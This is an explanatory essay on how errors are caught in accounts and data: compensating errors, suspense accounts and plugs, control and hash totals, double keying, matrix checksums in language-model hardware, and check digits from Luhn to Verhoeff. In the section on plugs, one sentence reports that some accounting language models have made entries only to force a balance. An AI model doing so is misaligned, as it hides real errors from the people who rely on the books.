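Cash books often had several columns, and at the foot of each page the bookkeeper carried the totals forward to the next. Dicksee told auditors to check that the columns had stayed separate, because mixing them up can leave the books in balance. If a bookkeeper carried €90 of rent into the repairs column, the total for rent would be €90 too low and the total for repairs €90 too high, so the two errors would cancel out.

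The balances alone may not show whether there were two mistakes or one. In Achievable's example of compensating errors, the amount customers owe is $3,000 too low and the value of equipment is $3,000 too high. Two separate errors could cause this, but so could a single $3,000 debit to the wrong account, a far more ordinary mistake.

Fraud is another common cause. Suppose a cashier steals a customer's €90 payment but credits the customer's account so that the customer doesn't complain. The credit has no matching debit to cash, so the totals will differ unless the cashier also changes another figure by €90. Dicksee recommended checking from the ledger back to the cash book, because that makes credits without a cash debit easier to find. He adds that large frauds had escaped notice because an auditor checked a ledger's balances one day and added them up the next, and somebody had altered figures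 in between.

### Suspense accounts and plugs

Suppose the only mistake is the €450 in the van account, which leaves the debits €90 too low, and nobody has found it yet. The bookkeeper can open a suspense account and put €90 on its debit side, so that both columns total €1,400. The exam-preparation company Physics Wallah describes a suspense account as a temporary account for a difference whose cause nobody can find.

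Once the bookkeeper finds the mistake, they correct it by debiting the van account €90 and crediting the suspense account €90. The van account then has the right amount and the suspense account is empty. According to aCOWtancy, errors that leave debits and credits equal need only a journal entry, while errors on one side also need a suspense account. A journal entry always has two sides, and a one-sided error leaves only one account to correct, so the suspense account provides the other side.

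This is a legitimate way to finish a draft of the accounts while the search goes on, since anyone who opens the ledger can see that €90 remains unexplained. But treating €90 as the size of the problem is dangerous, because errors can partly cancel out. A difference of €10, for example, may come from one error of €10, or from a debit that is €400 too high and a credit that is €390 too high.

Dicksee's rule lets auditors sometimes accept books that don't quite balance, provided that the difference is too small to matter and comes from one error rather than many. Ledgers with fewer than about 500 accounts should balance exactly. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because an auditor usually can't be sure there is only one error without finding it.

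A plug is an entry made only to force the totals to agree. In 1823, Encyclopaedia Britannica allowed bookkeepers to plug a small difference by entering it in profit and loss if searching further for the error did not seem worthwhile. It acknowledged that this entry had no matching debit or credit and described it as "balanced by some undiscovered error".

For the delivery business, this would mean increasing the loss by €90 to €180 and leaving the van at €450. The author also called the search for errors the most tedious and disagreeable part of bookkeeping, and in a large business a few days' work may well cost more than €90. But at the end of the year the bookkeeper transfers the profit or loss to the owner's capital, and the €90 goes with it. In a suspense account, the €90 would stay visible until somebody dealt with it.

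A plug can also look like a correction. Suppose the bookkeeper sees the €90 in suspense, remembers that the rent was €90, and assumes that nobody posted the debit. The bookkeeper debits rent with €90 and credits suspense, which clears it. But the rent debit was already there. The ledger now has the van at €450 and the rent at €180, which are the compensating errors in the table, and the trial balance no longer shows that anything is wrong.

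An empty suspense account therefore shows only that somebody has made entries of the right size. Physics Wallah tells students that the account need not come to zero after they correct the errors they found. An unexplained €90 left in the account is more useful to the next reader than a false explanation. Some language models that keep accounts have also made entries just to force a balance.

### Comparing the ledger with other records

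The bookkeeper needs outside evidence to find most of the errors that the trial balance misses. Such evidence includes the source document (the invoice or receipt behind an entry), a bank statement, a supplier's statement listing the invoices and payments in the supplier's own books, and a stock count.

Pixley points out that a firm's cash book and its bank's records seldom show the same balance, because the bank has yet to pay some cheques and credit some deposits. The bookkeeper adds those cheques to the cash book balance and subtracts those deposits. The result should equal the bank's figure.

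Suppose the delivery business keeps its money in a bank and has paid its €90 rent by cheque. If the bookkeeper recorded the payment, the cash account shows €370. The bank statement still shows €460 until the bank pays the cheque, and the unpaid cheque accounts for the difference. But if the bookkeeper forgot to record the rent, the cash account also shows €460 and matches the statement. The omission shows up only after the bank has paid the cheque and the statement balance falls to €370.

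An error of principle can remain even when the books match the bank statement perfectly. The statement confirms that €540 went to the van dealer, and the dealer's own books would agree, but neither shows which account the business used. To find the error, someone has to compare the entry with the invoice or the van itself. If the business buys a new engine, the invoice shows the item and its price, but an accountant still has to decide whether the engine is a repair or an improvement that adds to the van's value.

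The table adds two errors that upset the balance, for comparison.

| Error | Does the trial balance reveal it? | Other records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one half of a transaction posted | Yes | Journal |
| Transposition in one posting | Yes | Journal |
| Original entry, including a transposition before posting | No | Source document; bank statement for a payment, supplier's statement for a purchase on credit |
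| Omission | No | Supplier's statement or stock count for the stock; bank statement for the rent, once the bank has paid the cheque |
| Commission | No | Both suppliers' statements; source document if the wrong account is an expense |
| Principle | No | Source document, if it describes the purchase; the van itself |
| Complete reversal | No | Bank statement for a payment, supplier's statement for a purchase on credit |
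| Compensating errors | No | Journal for two posting errors; bank statement only if the cash account is wrong |

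## Control totals and repeated keying, from punched cards to matrix checksums

A bookkeeper who doubted an entry could usually find the invoice and the journal in the same office. Punched cards made such checks harder. Clerks typed each invoice or payment slip onto a card, where the position of a hole stood for a digit, and other people ran the cards through machines that sorted them, did the arithmetic and printed reports. They collected the documents into batches and took each batch through one step at a time. The person at the last machine had often never seen the original slips.

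A slip could go missing on the way, or somebody could punch it twice or with a wrong digit. A lost slip is an omission, so the trial balance does not reveal it. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, a guide for American accountants, calls input the weakest link in computer data processing and mentions a study of 100 installations in which input errors were the main operating problem. Van Ness (1962), in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing*, warns that the machines process incorrect data as fast as correct data, even when any person would notice the error.

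### Counts, control totals and hash totals

The simplest protection is to number the documents. IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961), a manual for users of the company's machines, shows a register in which a clerk lists every order by serial number and enters the date the order passes each stage. On the sample page, order 12843 still has no billing date several days after it arrived, so it is either waiting or lost. A gap in the numbers shows which document is missing, and a repeated number shows that somebody processed a document twice. The numbers do not show whether the rest of the document is correct.

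Counting the documents is quicker. The sender writes the number of documents on a ticket that travels with the batch, and the receiving department counts them again. The count can show that a document is missing but not which one, and it will still match if one document goes missing and somebody punches another twice.

A control total also protects the contents. Before processing, a clerk adds up one figure, such as the amount, from every document and writes the sum on the ticket. A machine later adds up the same figure from the cards, and the two sums must agree. IBM points out that the machine can often do this during a run it has to make anyway, so the check takes no extra time.

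A hash total is a control total over numbers whose sum has no meaning, such as account numbers. Van Ness adds 20 screws, 100 feet of wire and 50 gallons of paint to get 170. If the cards later add up to 160, a quantity has changed.

### A batch of three payments

Suppose three customers pay their bills. Account 4021 pays €150, account 3317 pays €80 and account 5580 pays €240. The clerk writes three control figures on the ticket: a count of 3, a money total of €470 and a hash total of 12,918 for the account numbers. The table shows how four errors affect these figures. The last column is a fourth possible check, which multiplies each account number by its amount and adds the results.

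| Error | Count | Money total (€) | Hash total | Sum of account number × amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 470 | 12,918 | 2,207,710 |
| Card for account 3317 lost | 2 | 390 | 9,601 | 1,942,350 |
| €240 punched as €420 | 3 | 650 | 12,918 | 3,212,110 |
| Account 3317 punched as 3371 | 3 | 470 | 12,972 | 2,212,030 |
| Amounts of accounts 4021 and 3317 swapped | 3 | 470 | 12,918 | 2,158,430 |

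The lost card changes all three figures on the ticket. The money total is €80 too low and the hash total is 3,317 too low, so the clerk can tell whose payment is missing. The transposed amount changes only the money total, and the transposed account number changes only the hash total. Without a hash total, the €80 would go to account 3371, if that account exists, and the batch would seem correct.

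The swap passes all three checks because every account number and amount is still in the batch, and none of the checks depends on which amount belongs to which account. The customer who paid €150 gets credit for €80, and the customer who paid €80 gets credit for €150.

The fourth check does depend on this. If accounts A and B should have amounts p and q, and somebody swaps the amounts, the sum changes by

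(Ap + Bq) − (Aq + Bp) = (A − B)(p − q).

Here that is 704 × 70 = 49,280. The result is zero only if the two accounts or the two amounts are the same, in which case the swap makes no difference. But someone has to do a multiplication for every document before processing. Davis describes clerks preparing their totals on adding machines, which would have made this slow.

Even the fourth check misses some changes. If the three payments change by +€22.63, −€15.59 and −€7.04, all four figures stay the same. These checks protect much better against carelessness than against fraud, because a typist is very unlikely to make these changes by accident, but someone who wanted to move money between accounts could work them out.

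Another weakness is that the totals sent with the documents can themselves be wrong, which according to Van Ness was the biggest problem in balancing. After a mismatch, somebody therefore has to compare the cards with the slips, and Davis recommends keeping batches small enough to search. IBM's users also kept a sheet of daily totals, so that if a month's accounts did not balance, they could find the day the difference arose.

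Van Ness's payroll example shows how little a total can reveal about individual changes. In the first week of 1960, a company's file grew from 1,074 employees to 1,076, and the sum of their hourly wages rose by $4.000. The company could have added two employees at $2.000 an hour, or ten could have joined and eight left, with the two groups' total hourly wages differing by $4.000. The payroll department therefore compared every change with its source document to catch compensating errors.

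### Control totals without batches

Control totals are easy to prepare when documents are collected in batches. Price Waterhouse's *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a booklet the accounting firm wrote for IBM, considers what to do when they aren't. The IBM 305 RAMAC, an early computer with disk storage, could process each order as it came in. It updated the stock record, printed the invoice and charged the customer in one run, overwriting the old balances with new ones.

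Price Waterhouse suggested using figures that other departments already kept, such as the total cash deposited, as control totals. The computer could also add up its own input, but such a total cannot reveal an order that never reached the computer. If there was no time to prepare totals in advance, staff were to keep the input documents and add them up afterwards.

These controls outlasted punched cards. *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003), an audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general, includes federal guidelines that still recommend record counts, control totals and checks for missing serial numbers. For systems without batches, the guidelines suggest treating each day's transactions as a group. They also recommend passing totals from program to program, so that each can check that it received everything the previous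 one sent.

Files for bank transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the main US network for payments such as wages and bills, still carry a hash total. Each batch ends with a record containing a count, the total debits, the total credits and an "entry hash", which is the sum of the receiving banks' identification numbers, using only the first eight digits of each. If the sum has more than ten digits, only the last ten are kept. The hash excludes customers' account numbers, so a payment to the wrong customer of the right bank leaves it unchanged.

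### Crossfooting and zero balancing

Some checks need no ticket because they compare figures within one report. Crossfooting means adding and subtracting across a row of totals to see whether they agree. On a payroll sheet, earnings must equal deductions plus take-home pay. In IBM's example, the totals in dollars are

2,405.79 = 328.99 + 11.35 + 27.77 + 5.96 + 2,031.72,

where the last figure is take-home pay. The check detects a mistake in any single column, whether an operator mispunched a deduction or a machine added wrongly. It misses a deduction in the wrong column. It also misses wrong hours. If a clerk credits someone with 50 hours instead of 40, the machine calculates earnings, tax and take-home pay from the same wrong number, and they still agree.

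In zero balancing, the machine subtracts the items on an invoice from the invoice total, and the result should be zero. One invoice in IBM's example has items of $41.20 and $33.05 and a total of $74.25. The check is much like the rule that debits equal credits, but applied to one invoice at a time. If it fails, the clerk knows which invoice to look at. It doesn't catch a charge to the wrong department, because the amounts still balance.

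Van Ness gives an example in which the sums agree but the record is impossible. A company's stock cards had to satisfy the equation: parts on hand + parts on order − parts required = parts available. The company needs and orders 100 parts, but the supplier sends 101. The machine adds 101 to the parts on hand and subtracts 101 from the parts on order, which leaves −1 on order and none available. The equation holds (101 − 1 − 100 = 0), but a company can't have −1 parts on order, and this one has a part to spare. The operators had to wire the machine to check for negative orders as well.

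### Typing everything twice

Control totals protect only the figures that somebody adds up. To check every digit on a card, offices had a second operator retype the data on a verifier, a machine that looked like a card punch but made no holes for the data. As Van Ness describes it, the operator reads the original document and presses a key, and the verifier compares that digit with the hole in the card. If they agree, the card moves to the next column. If not, the machine stops and a red light comes on. The operator checks the document and retypes the digit, in case the mistake was in the second typing. If the digit and the hole still disagree, the machine cuts a notch above that column, and somebody punches a new card. A card with no errors gets a notch at its right edge.

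For example, a keypunch operator types job number 785461 as 795461. When the second operator presses 8 in the second column, the verifier stops. A control total of hours worked would not catch this error, because the hours are right.

Operators made enough mistakes to justify the effort. Davis reports that experienced operators averaged between one error in 1,600 keystrokes and one in 4,300. Van Ness estimates 80,000 keystrokes in a working day, so an operator would make roughly 19 to 50 errors a day.

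If the two operators make mistakes independently, hardly any should get through. At the higher rate of one in 1,600, both operators will mistype the same digit once in 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.56 million keystrokes. If all nine wrong digits are equally likely, the operators will type the same wrong digit about once in 23 million keystrokes. At 80,000 keystrokes a day, that is one undetected error every 288 working days.

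But the operators read the same document. Van Ness warns that if someone writes a 5 that looks like a 3, both may type 3. Suppose one digit in 100,000 (an invented figure) is this badly written. Then 0.8 errors a day get through, about 230 times as many as get through by coincidence. More careful typing would not help, because both operators typed what they saw.

Verification also doubles the cost of entering data, and Davis describes several ways of avoiding it. A department store used a check digit for each customer's account number and a control total for the amounts, and typed the date and department only once per batch, so nobody had to type the sales slips again. This is cheaper than verification and catches most typing errors, but it has the same gap as the three-payment batch. If the operator swaps the amounts of two customers, both account numbers are valid and the total is right,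 so the checks miss an error that a verifier would have caught.

### Evidence on double data entry

Medical researchers and psychologists still type the same forms twice, now with a computer comparing the two versions. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, type them twice, or type them once and then check the screen against the paper. The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who typed once without checking. Two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistent a questionnaire is.

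In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) planted errors in 680 entries and asked 38 students to find them. On average, 12.42 errors remained after checking by eye, 1.14 after another person read the data aloud, and 0.47 after typing everything again. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and only seven students were in the reading group. Pacioli's bookkeeper checked in a way close to reading aloud, with a helper and two sets of dots, and the method seems to have been a good one.

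Ordinary typing is often more accurate than in these experiments. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared ways of entering questionnaires from 200 patients with hip replacements. In 21,608 tick-box fields, single typing left 8 errors, while double typing and a scanner each left 1. A scanner may therefore be as accurate as double typing for tick-box forms.

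*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 93 papers. It estimates that 0.29% of fields are wrong after single entry and 0.14% after double entry. If typing errors were independent, both typists would get the same field wrong in only about 0.0008% of cases (0.0029 × 0.0029). Differences between the studies may explain some of the gap between this figure and 0.14%, since few of them compared methods directly. But the gap is also consistent with many of the remaining errors having a common cause, such as bad handwriting, or arising when somebody settles a disagreement between the typists the wrong way.

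Garza and colleagues found a far higher error rate, 6.57%, when staff extracted data from patients' medical records, which means reading through a file and deciding what to write on the form. In a rough example with 10,000 fields and average error rates for both steps, extraction produces 657 errors and single typing produces 29. Typing everything twice cuts the 29 to 14, which reduces the total by about 2%, from 686 to 671. If the form has the wrong blood pressure, both typists will copy it. Somebody has to check the medical record to find that error, and if the nurse wrote down the wrong number in the first place, the record will be wrong too.

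*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports initial error rates of 0.02% to 2.12% at four study sites, and 0% after staff had corrected the differences between two typed versions of the data. The 0% means that no known differences remained, and it leaves out any field that both typists got wrong in the same way. Comparing the answers of two language models likewise misses any mistake they share.

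Whether keying data twice is worth the extra work depends on what the data are for. In four trials of the deworming drug albendazole, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that it reduced typing errors but had little effect on estimates of how common the infections were or how well the drug worked. Davis describes a company that skipped verification of 15,000 market-research questionnaires because a few wrong answers would hardly change the percentages. Instead, it used a program to look for missing or impossible answers. A payroll office can't take this approach, because each employee cares whether their own pay is right.

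### Row and column checksums

Control totals can also check arithmetic. IBM's manual has a method for checking many multiplications at once. Suppose a machine has to calculate 4 × 7 and 8 × 9. The operator chooses a "proof factor" larger than 4 and 8, such as 10, and the machine also calculates (10 − 4) × 7 and (10 − 8) × 9. The four results are 28, 42, 72 and 18, which add up to 160. This must equal 10 × (7 + 9), because each pair of products adds up to 10 times the second number. If the machine gets one product wrong, the sums differ. But if someone enters 5 instead of 4, the first pair becomes 35 and 35, which still add up to 70, so the check passes.

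In 1984, Huang and Abraham introduced a similar check for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Their method adds checksums, or control totals, to the matrices before multiplying them (Khosla, 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*). To find an entry in the product of matrices A and B, one multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds the results. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

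For the check, the computer first adds up the columns of A, which gives an extra row (4, 6), and the rows of B, which gives an extra column with 11 and 15. It then multiplies the enlarged matrices:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The computer calculates 62 from the extra row, as 4 × 5 + 6 × 7, without using 19 or 43. But 19 + 43 must also be 62, because adding up the rows of A and then multiplying by B gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding up the rows of the product. The same holds for every row and column in the table.

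Suppose a fault in the chip turns 50 into 58. The second row now adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. Only one entry is in both, so the computer can locate the error and subtract 8 to correct it. Hamming's overlapping checks locate a wrong binary digit in much the same way.

Some errors still cancel. If the entries in the first row change by +8 and −8, and those in the second row by −8 and +8, every row and column still has the right sum. Checksums also don't catch the matrix version of an error of original entry. If somebody enters 3 instead of 2 in A before the computer calculates the checksums, the computer will multiply the wrong matrices correctly and the checksums will match.

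For large matrices, the check takes much less computation than the multiplication itself. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, A and B, takes about 69 billion multiplications. In a simpler version that checks only the rows, the computer adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column, which takes about 17 million multiplications.

### Checksums inside language models

Language models spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so engineers have adapted the method to them. The danger is silent data corruption, meaning undetected errors in a chip's calculations. Khosla notes that Google and Meta have reported it in their data centres.

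Rounding makes checksums harder to use in practice. Language models often use a format called bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits (binary digits) and so keeps two or three significant decimal digits. The two ways of calculating a checksum then give slightly different results even if the chip works perfectly. The computer therefore has to tolerate small differences, and it can miss real errors that are equally small.

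Khosla measured how large these harmless differences are in 20,000 multiplications and set the tolerance so that a false alarm should occur about once in a million. Khosla then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips (76%) in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Khosla's target, set before the experiment, was 90%. The check caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest bits, which change a number by about 0.4% to 3%.

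An earlier version of the test compared only the grand totals of the row checksums and missed every change of sign. When Khosla compared the rows one at a time, the check caught 155 of 200. Davis's advice to keep batches small applies here too, since one wrong number stands out more in a row than among millions of entries.

Tests on chips with real faults are less encouraging. Khosla reports that when Ma and colleagues (2025) tried checksums on 15 faulty computers, the checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them, apparently because the errors were small enough to look like rounding. The test used a more precise number format than bfloat16, so bfloat16's coarse rounding was not the cause. A passed checksum therefore does not prove that a chip is healthy.

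Small errors may not matter much, because a language model often gives the same answer despite them. To avoid unnecessary recalculation, *ReaLM* (2025) first measures how much error models can tolerate by introducing errors into them, then repeats a calculation only if the checksums suggest serious damage. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) studies another way of detecting such faults, but still favors checksums for the router, the component in some large models that decides which parts handle each piece of text.

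In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three models on thirteen kinds of task. They suggest using checksums only in layers whose output is no larger than their input, because errors tend to grow when a layer reduces the number of values and to fade when it increases them. They also propose generating the first piece of the answer twice and comparing the two versions, since an error there can affect everything that follows. The verifier checked punched cards in a similar way.

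Both methods can catch a faulty chip, but not a false answer from a model that is running correctly. Suppose a model reads the invoice for the delivery business's €540 van and wrongly classifies it as a repair. The chip has multiplied every matrix correctly, so all the checksums agree. Running the same model on the same invoice again, with no random choice of words, will also produce "repair".

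## Check digits, 1954 to the present

A hash total protects account numbers only while they are processed in a batch. When a customer writes a single number on a payment slip, the clerk has no total to compare it with. A check digit lets each number be checked on its own. The office that issues the number calculates one extra digit from the others and puts it at the end. Anyone who receives the number later can repeat the calculation and see whether the last digit matches.

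### Luhn's method

The best-known check digit comes from Hans Peter Luhn, an inventor at IBM, who applied for a patent on 6 January 1954. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Hans Peter Luhn and the Birth of the Hashing Algorithm*, Luhn had designed a hand-held mechanical device for verifying identification numbers, which were becoming common and were easy to copy wrongly. IT History Society's *Hans Peter Luhn* says the method is now used for credit cards, mobile phones and Canadian social insurance numbers, among other things. The University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* explains that its use for credit cards is part of an international standard.

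Calculating the check digit starts with doubling every second digit of the number, from the last digit leftward. If doubling gives a two-digit result, its two digits are added together. The check digit is the digit that brings the sum of these results and the undoubled digits to a multiple of 10.

In account 3317 from the batch of three payments, the 7 becomes 14, and 1 + 4 = 5. The second 3 becomes 6, and the 1 and the first 3 stay the same. The total is 3 + 6 + 1 + 5 = 15, so a check digit of 5 brings it to 20, and the full number is 33175. If somebody punches 3371 instead of 3317, the card has 33715. The total including the check digit is then 3 + 6 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 23, which is not a multiple of 10, so the machine can reject the card without reading the rest of the batch.

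The next table shows what doubling does to each digit. The last row is the doubled value minus the digit, plus 10 if the result is negative.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Every digit from 0 to 9 appears once in the second row, so changing any one digit of the number, doubled or not, changes the last digit of the total. The method therefore catches every single-digit error. This is why Luhn added the two digits of results such as 14. With plain doubling, 0 and 5 would give 0 and 10, which both end in 0, and the check would miss a 0 written as a 5.

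A swap of adjacent digits goes undetected only if both digits have the same value in the last row, which is true only of 0 and 9. Accounts 2094 and 2904 both have the check digit 1, so if a typist turns 20941 into 29041, the number still passes. The method also misses every swap of two digits with one digit between them, because it treats both positions the same way. For example, 40212 and 20412 are both valid.

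### Why sums modulo 10 always miss something

Luhn's method works modulo 10, so only the remainder after division by 10 matters. A simpler kind of check multiplies each digit by a fixed weight and requires the sum to be a multiple of 10. American supermarket barcodes alternate the weights 3 and 1. No choice of weights lets such a check catch both all single-digit errors and all transpositions of neighbouring digits.

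Suppose a digit with weight w changes from a to b. The sum changes by w(b − a). If w is even and the digit changes by 5, this is a multiple of 10 and the check misses the error. A check that catches every single-digit error must therefore have only odd weights. Now let neighbouring digits a and b, with weights v and w, change places. The sum changes by

(vb + wa) − (va + wb) = (w − v)(a − b).

Since the weights v and w are both odd, w − v is even. If the adjacent digits a and b differ by 5, swapping them changes the weighted sum by (w − v)(a − b), which is again a multiple of 10, so the check misses the transposition. Barcodes have this gap, so a scanner accepts 16 in place of 61. According to Kirtland (2016), in *Secure Data Transmission*, barcodes catch 89% of transpositions.

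Luhn's method replaces some digits by others before adding, so it is not a weighted sum, but no choice of replacements can catch every transposition as well as every single-digit error. Let P(x) be the value that replaces digit x in one position and Q(x) the value that replaces it in the next. To catch single-digit errors, P and Q must each use all ten digits once. To catch every transposition, the ten differences P(x) − Q(x) must also leave ten different remainders when divided by 10. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the sum of the differences would have to end in 5, but it is 45 − 45 = 0. At least one pair of digits can therefore be swapped undetected. Luhn's method misses only the pair 0 and 9, out of 45 pairs, which is the best any sum modulo 10 can do.

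Kirtland credits this theorem to Gumm in 1985. Verhoeff's *Error Detecting Decimal Codes* (1969) already contains essentially the same proof.

### Modulus 11 and its extra symbol

Dividing the weighted sum by 11 instead of 10 lets the check catch any single wrong digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits, provided the weights lie between 1 and 10 and neighbouring weights differ. Replacing a digit a, which has weight w, with b changes the sum by w(b − a). Swapping a with a neighbouring digit b, which has weight v, changes it by (w − v)(b − a). Because 11 is prime, either product can be a multiple of 11 only if one of its factors is, and under these conditions none of them is.

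The older ten-character book number, ISBN-10, uses the weights 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. In Kirtland's example, 1-86197-876-6, the weighted sum is 297, or 27 × 11.

The drawback is that the check digit sometimes has to be 10. With the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, account 3317 has a sum of 44 before the check digit, so its check digit is 0. Account 3312 has a sum of 34 and needs a 10 to reach 44. Book publishers write the 10 as X. A bank that wants only digits can skip the numbers that would need an X, but if it already has customers, it has to give about one in eleven of them a new number. Some offices used 0 for both 0 and 10, which Verhoeff considered worse than the original problem, because the check no longer catches all single-digit errors.

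### Errors in real account numbers

The usefulness of a check digit depends on the errors people make. Verhoeff obtained error records from two Dutch clearing houses, which transferred payments between accounts. The main sample has 22,733 pairs, each with a correct number and the wrong number that someone wrote instead. In 5,342 pairs the two numbers had different lengths, most often because someone had omitted or added digits. An office whose numbers all have the same length can catch those errors by counting digits.

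Verhoeff analysed the largest group, 12,112 pairs in which both numbers had six digits.

| Type of error | Example | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 3317 → 3517 | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Neighbouring digits transposed | 3317 → 3371 | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Digits swapped across a third | 4021 → 2041 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Twin error | 3317 → 5517 | 67 | 0.6% |
| Phonetic error | 30 → 13 | 59 | 0.5% |
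| Other errors in two digits | | 408 | 3.4% |
| Three or more wrong digits | | 668 | 5.5% |

The most common substitution was a 3 in place of a 5, which occurred 431 times and matches Van Ness's example of a 5 that looks like a 3. A 0 became a 7 only four times. Almost 30% of the single-digit errors were in the last position, perhaps because typists work from left to right and have to remember the last digit longest.

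Phonetic errors come from numbers that sound alike, such as thirty and thirteen. Verhoeff found few of them with an 8 and suggested that this was because the Dutch words for 80 and 18, "tachtig" and "achttien", are easier to tell apart than the other pairs.

Customers with many payments had more chances to appear in the sample, and one pair, 903559 written as 145379, occurs 89 times. Verhoeff mentions that a frequent error of this kind may come from a misprint on somebody's bills. In other samples, single-digit errors made up 60% to 95% of the total, so the exact percentages do not apply to other offices. But single-digit errors were the largest class in every sample, so a check that misses some of them has a serious weakness.

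### A code based on the pentagon

Verhoeff constructed a code whose single decimal check digit catches all single-digit errors and all transpositions. Several writers later published what they believed were proofs that no such code could exist, and this belief helped make modulus 11 popular. The proofs held only for addition modulo 10, but a check digit need not use addition.

Verhoeff's main alternative uses the movements of a regular pentagon. A pentagon cut out of card can be put back in its hole in ten ways, by five turns (including no turn at all) and five flips. The digits 0 to 4 stand for the turns and 5 to 9 for the flips. Making two movements in a row always has the same result as one of the ten, so digits can be combined using a table much like an addition table. Mathematicians call this system the dihedral group of order 10.

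Write a flip as 5 + j or 5 + k, where j and k are between 0 and 4. In the version that Kirtland gives, the rules are as follows, with every sum or difference in brackets reduced to its remainder after division by 5:

- turn a, then turn b: (a + b)
- turn a, then flip 5 + k: 5 + (a + k)
- flip 5 + j, then turn b: 5 + (j − b)
- flip 5 + j, then flip 5 + k: (j − k)

The order now matters. Combining 3 with 8 gives 6, but 8 with 3 gives 5. In ordinary addition the order makes no difference, so a plain sum of digits misses every transposition. Two turns still give the same result in either order, however, and combining the digits directly would miss a third of all transpositions. The scheme therefore first replaces each digit according to its position. Kirtland's version exchanges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, leaves 0 alone, and moves 5 to 6, 6 to 7, 7 to 8, 8 to 9 and 9 to 5. It applies this replacement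 once to the digit next to the check digit, twice to the next digit to the left, and so on.

For account 3317, the four digits become 3, 2, 1 and 8. Combining 3 with 2 gives 0, combining 0 with 1 gives 1, and combining 1 with 8 gives 9. The check digit has to bring the result to 0. Combining 9 with 9 gives 0, so the check digit is 9 and the full number is 33179. The two accounts that Luhn's method confuses, 2094 and 2904, get different check digits, 7 and 8.

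To see that the code catches every transposition, write r(a) for the replacement of a. A transposition escapes only if r(a) combined with b gives the same result as r(b) combined with a. There are three cases:

- If a and b are both turns, the results are (b − a) and (a − b). They differ by twice b − a, which is never a multiple of 5.
- If they are two flips, 5 + j and 5 + k, the results are (j + 1 − k) and (k + 1 − j). These differ by twice j − k, which is never a multiple of 5 either.
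- If a is a turn and b is the flip 5 + k, the results are 5 + (k − a) and 5 + (k + 1 − a), which are never equal.

The remaining digits cannot cancel the difference, because every digit appears exactly once in each row and column of the combination table. For the same reason, the code catches every single-digit error. Verhoeff searched for replacements that would also work well against rarer errors. The best resulting codes catch about 96% of twin errors and 94% of swaps between two digits with a third between them.

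### Rival codes on the same errors

Verhoeff then tried 47 checks on the 12,112 pairs. A check misses an error if it gives the same result for the right number and the wrong one. The table shows how many errors some of these checks missed.

| Check | One wrong digit | Two wrong digits | Three or more | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits, modulo 10 | 0 | 1,397 | 73 | 1,470 |
| Weights 3 and 1, modulo 10 | 0 | 265 | 135 | 400 |
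| Luhn's method | 0 | 167 | 52 | 219 |
| Colenbrander's code, modulo 10 | 0 | 78 | 34 | 112 |
| Best pentagon code | 0 | 56 | 50 | 106 |
| Weights 2, 4, 8, ..., modulo 11 | 0 | 38 | 55 | 93 |
| The same, with 0 also used for 10 | 185 | 74 | 64 | 323 |

Luhn's method missed 1.8% of the errors and the best pentagon code 0.9%. Of the 167 two-digit errors that Luhn's method missed, 99 were swaps of two digits on either side of a third. Its well-known failure to distinguish 09 from 90 therefore mattered less in practice than its failure to catch these swaps, which Luhn could have fixed by varying the treatment of digits more from position to position. A. D. Colenbrander, an oculist in Leiden who needed patient numbers for a hospital, used a different replacement in each position. His code still misses swaps of one pair of neighbouring digits, as every such code must, but it did almost as well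 as Verhoeff's.

Modulus 11 has the best result in the table, partly because it allows fewer valid numbers. At most 90,910 of the million possible six-digit numbers satisfy a modulus 11 check, compared with 100,000 for a pure decimal code. When the check digit 0 was also used to represent 10, the check missed 185 single-digit errors, and the total number of undetected errors more than tripled.

Verhoeff thought the sample too small to rank the better codes, and repeated errors also distorted the results. One of the other checks used the weights 1, 3, 9 and 7 in rotation. It gives totals of 103 for 903559 and 113 for 145379. Because these totals end in the same digit, the check missed all 89 copies of that error, about a quarter of its 347 misses. Verhoeff therefore ran a second test on 2,136 pairs, without single-digit errors or duplicates. Luhn's method missed 201 of these, the best pentagon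 code 86 and the best modulus 11 code 73.

### Damm's table and the IBAN

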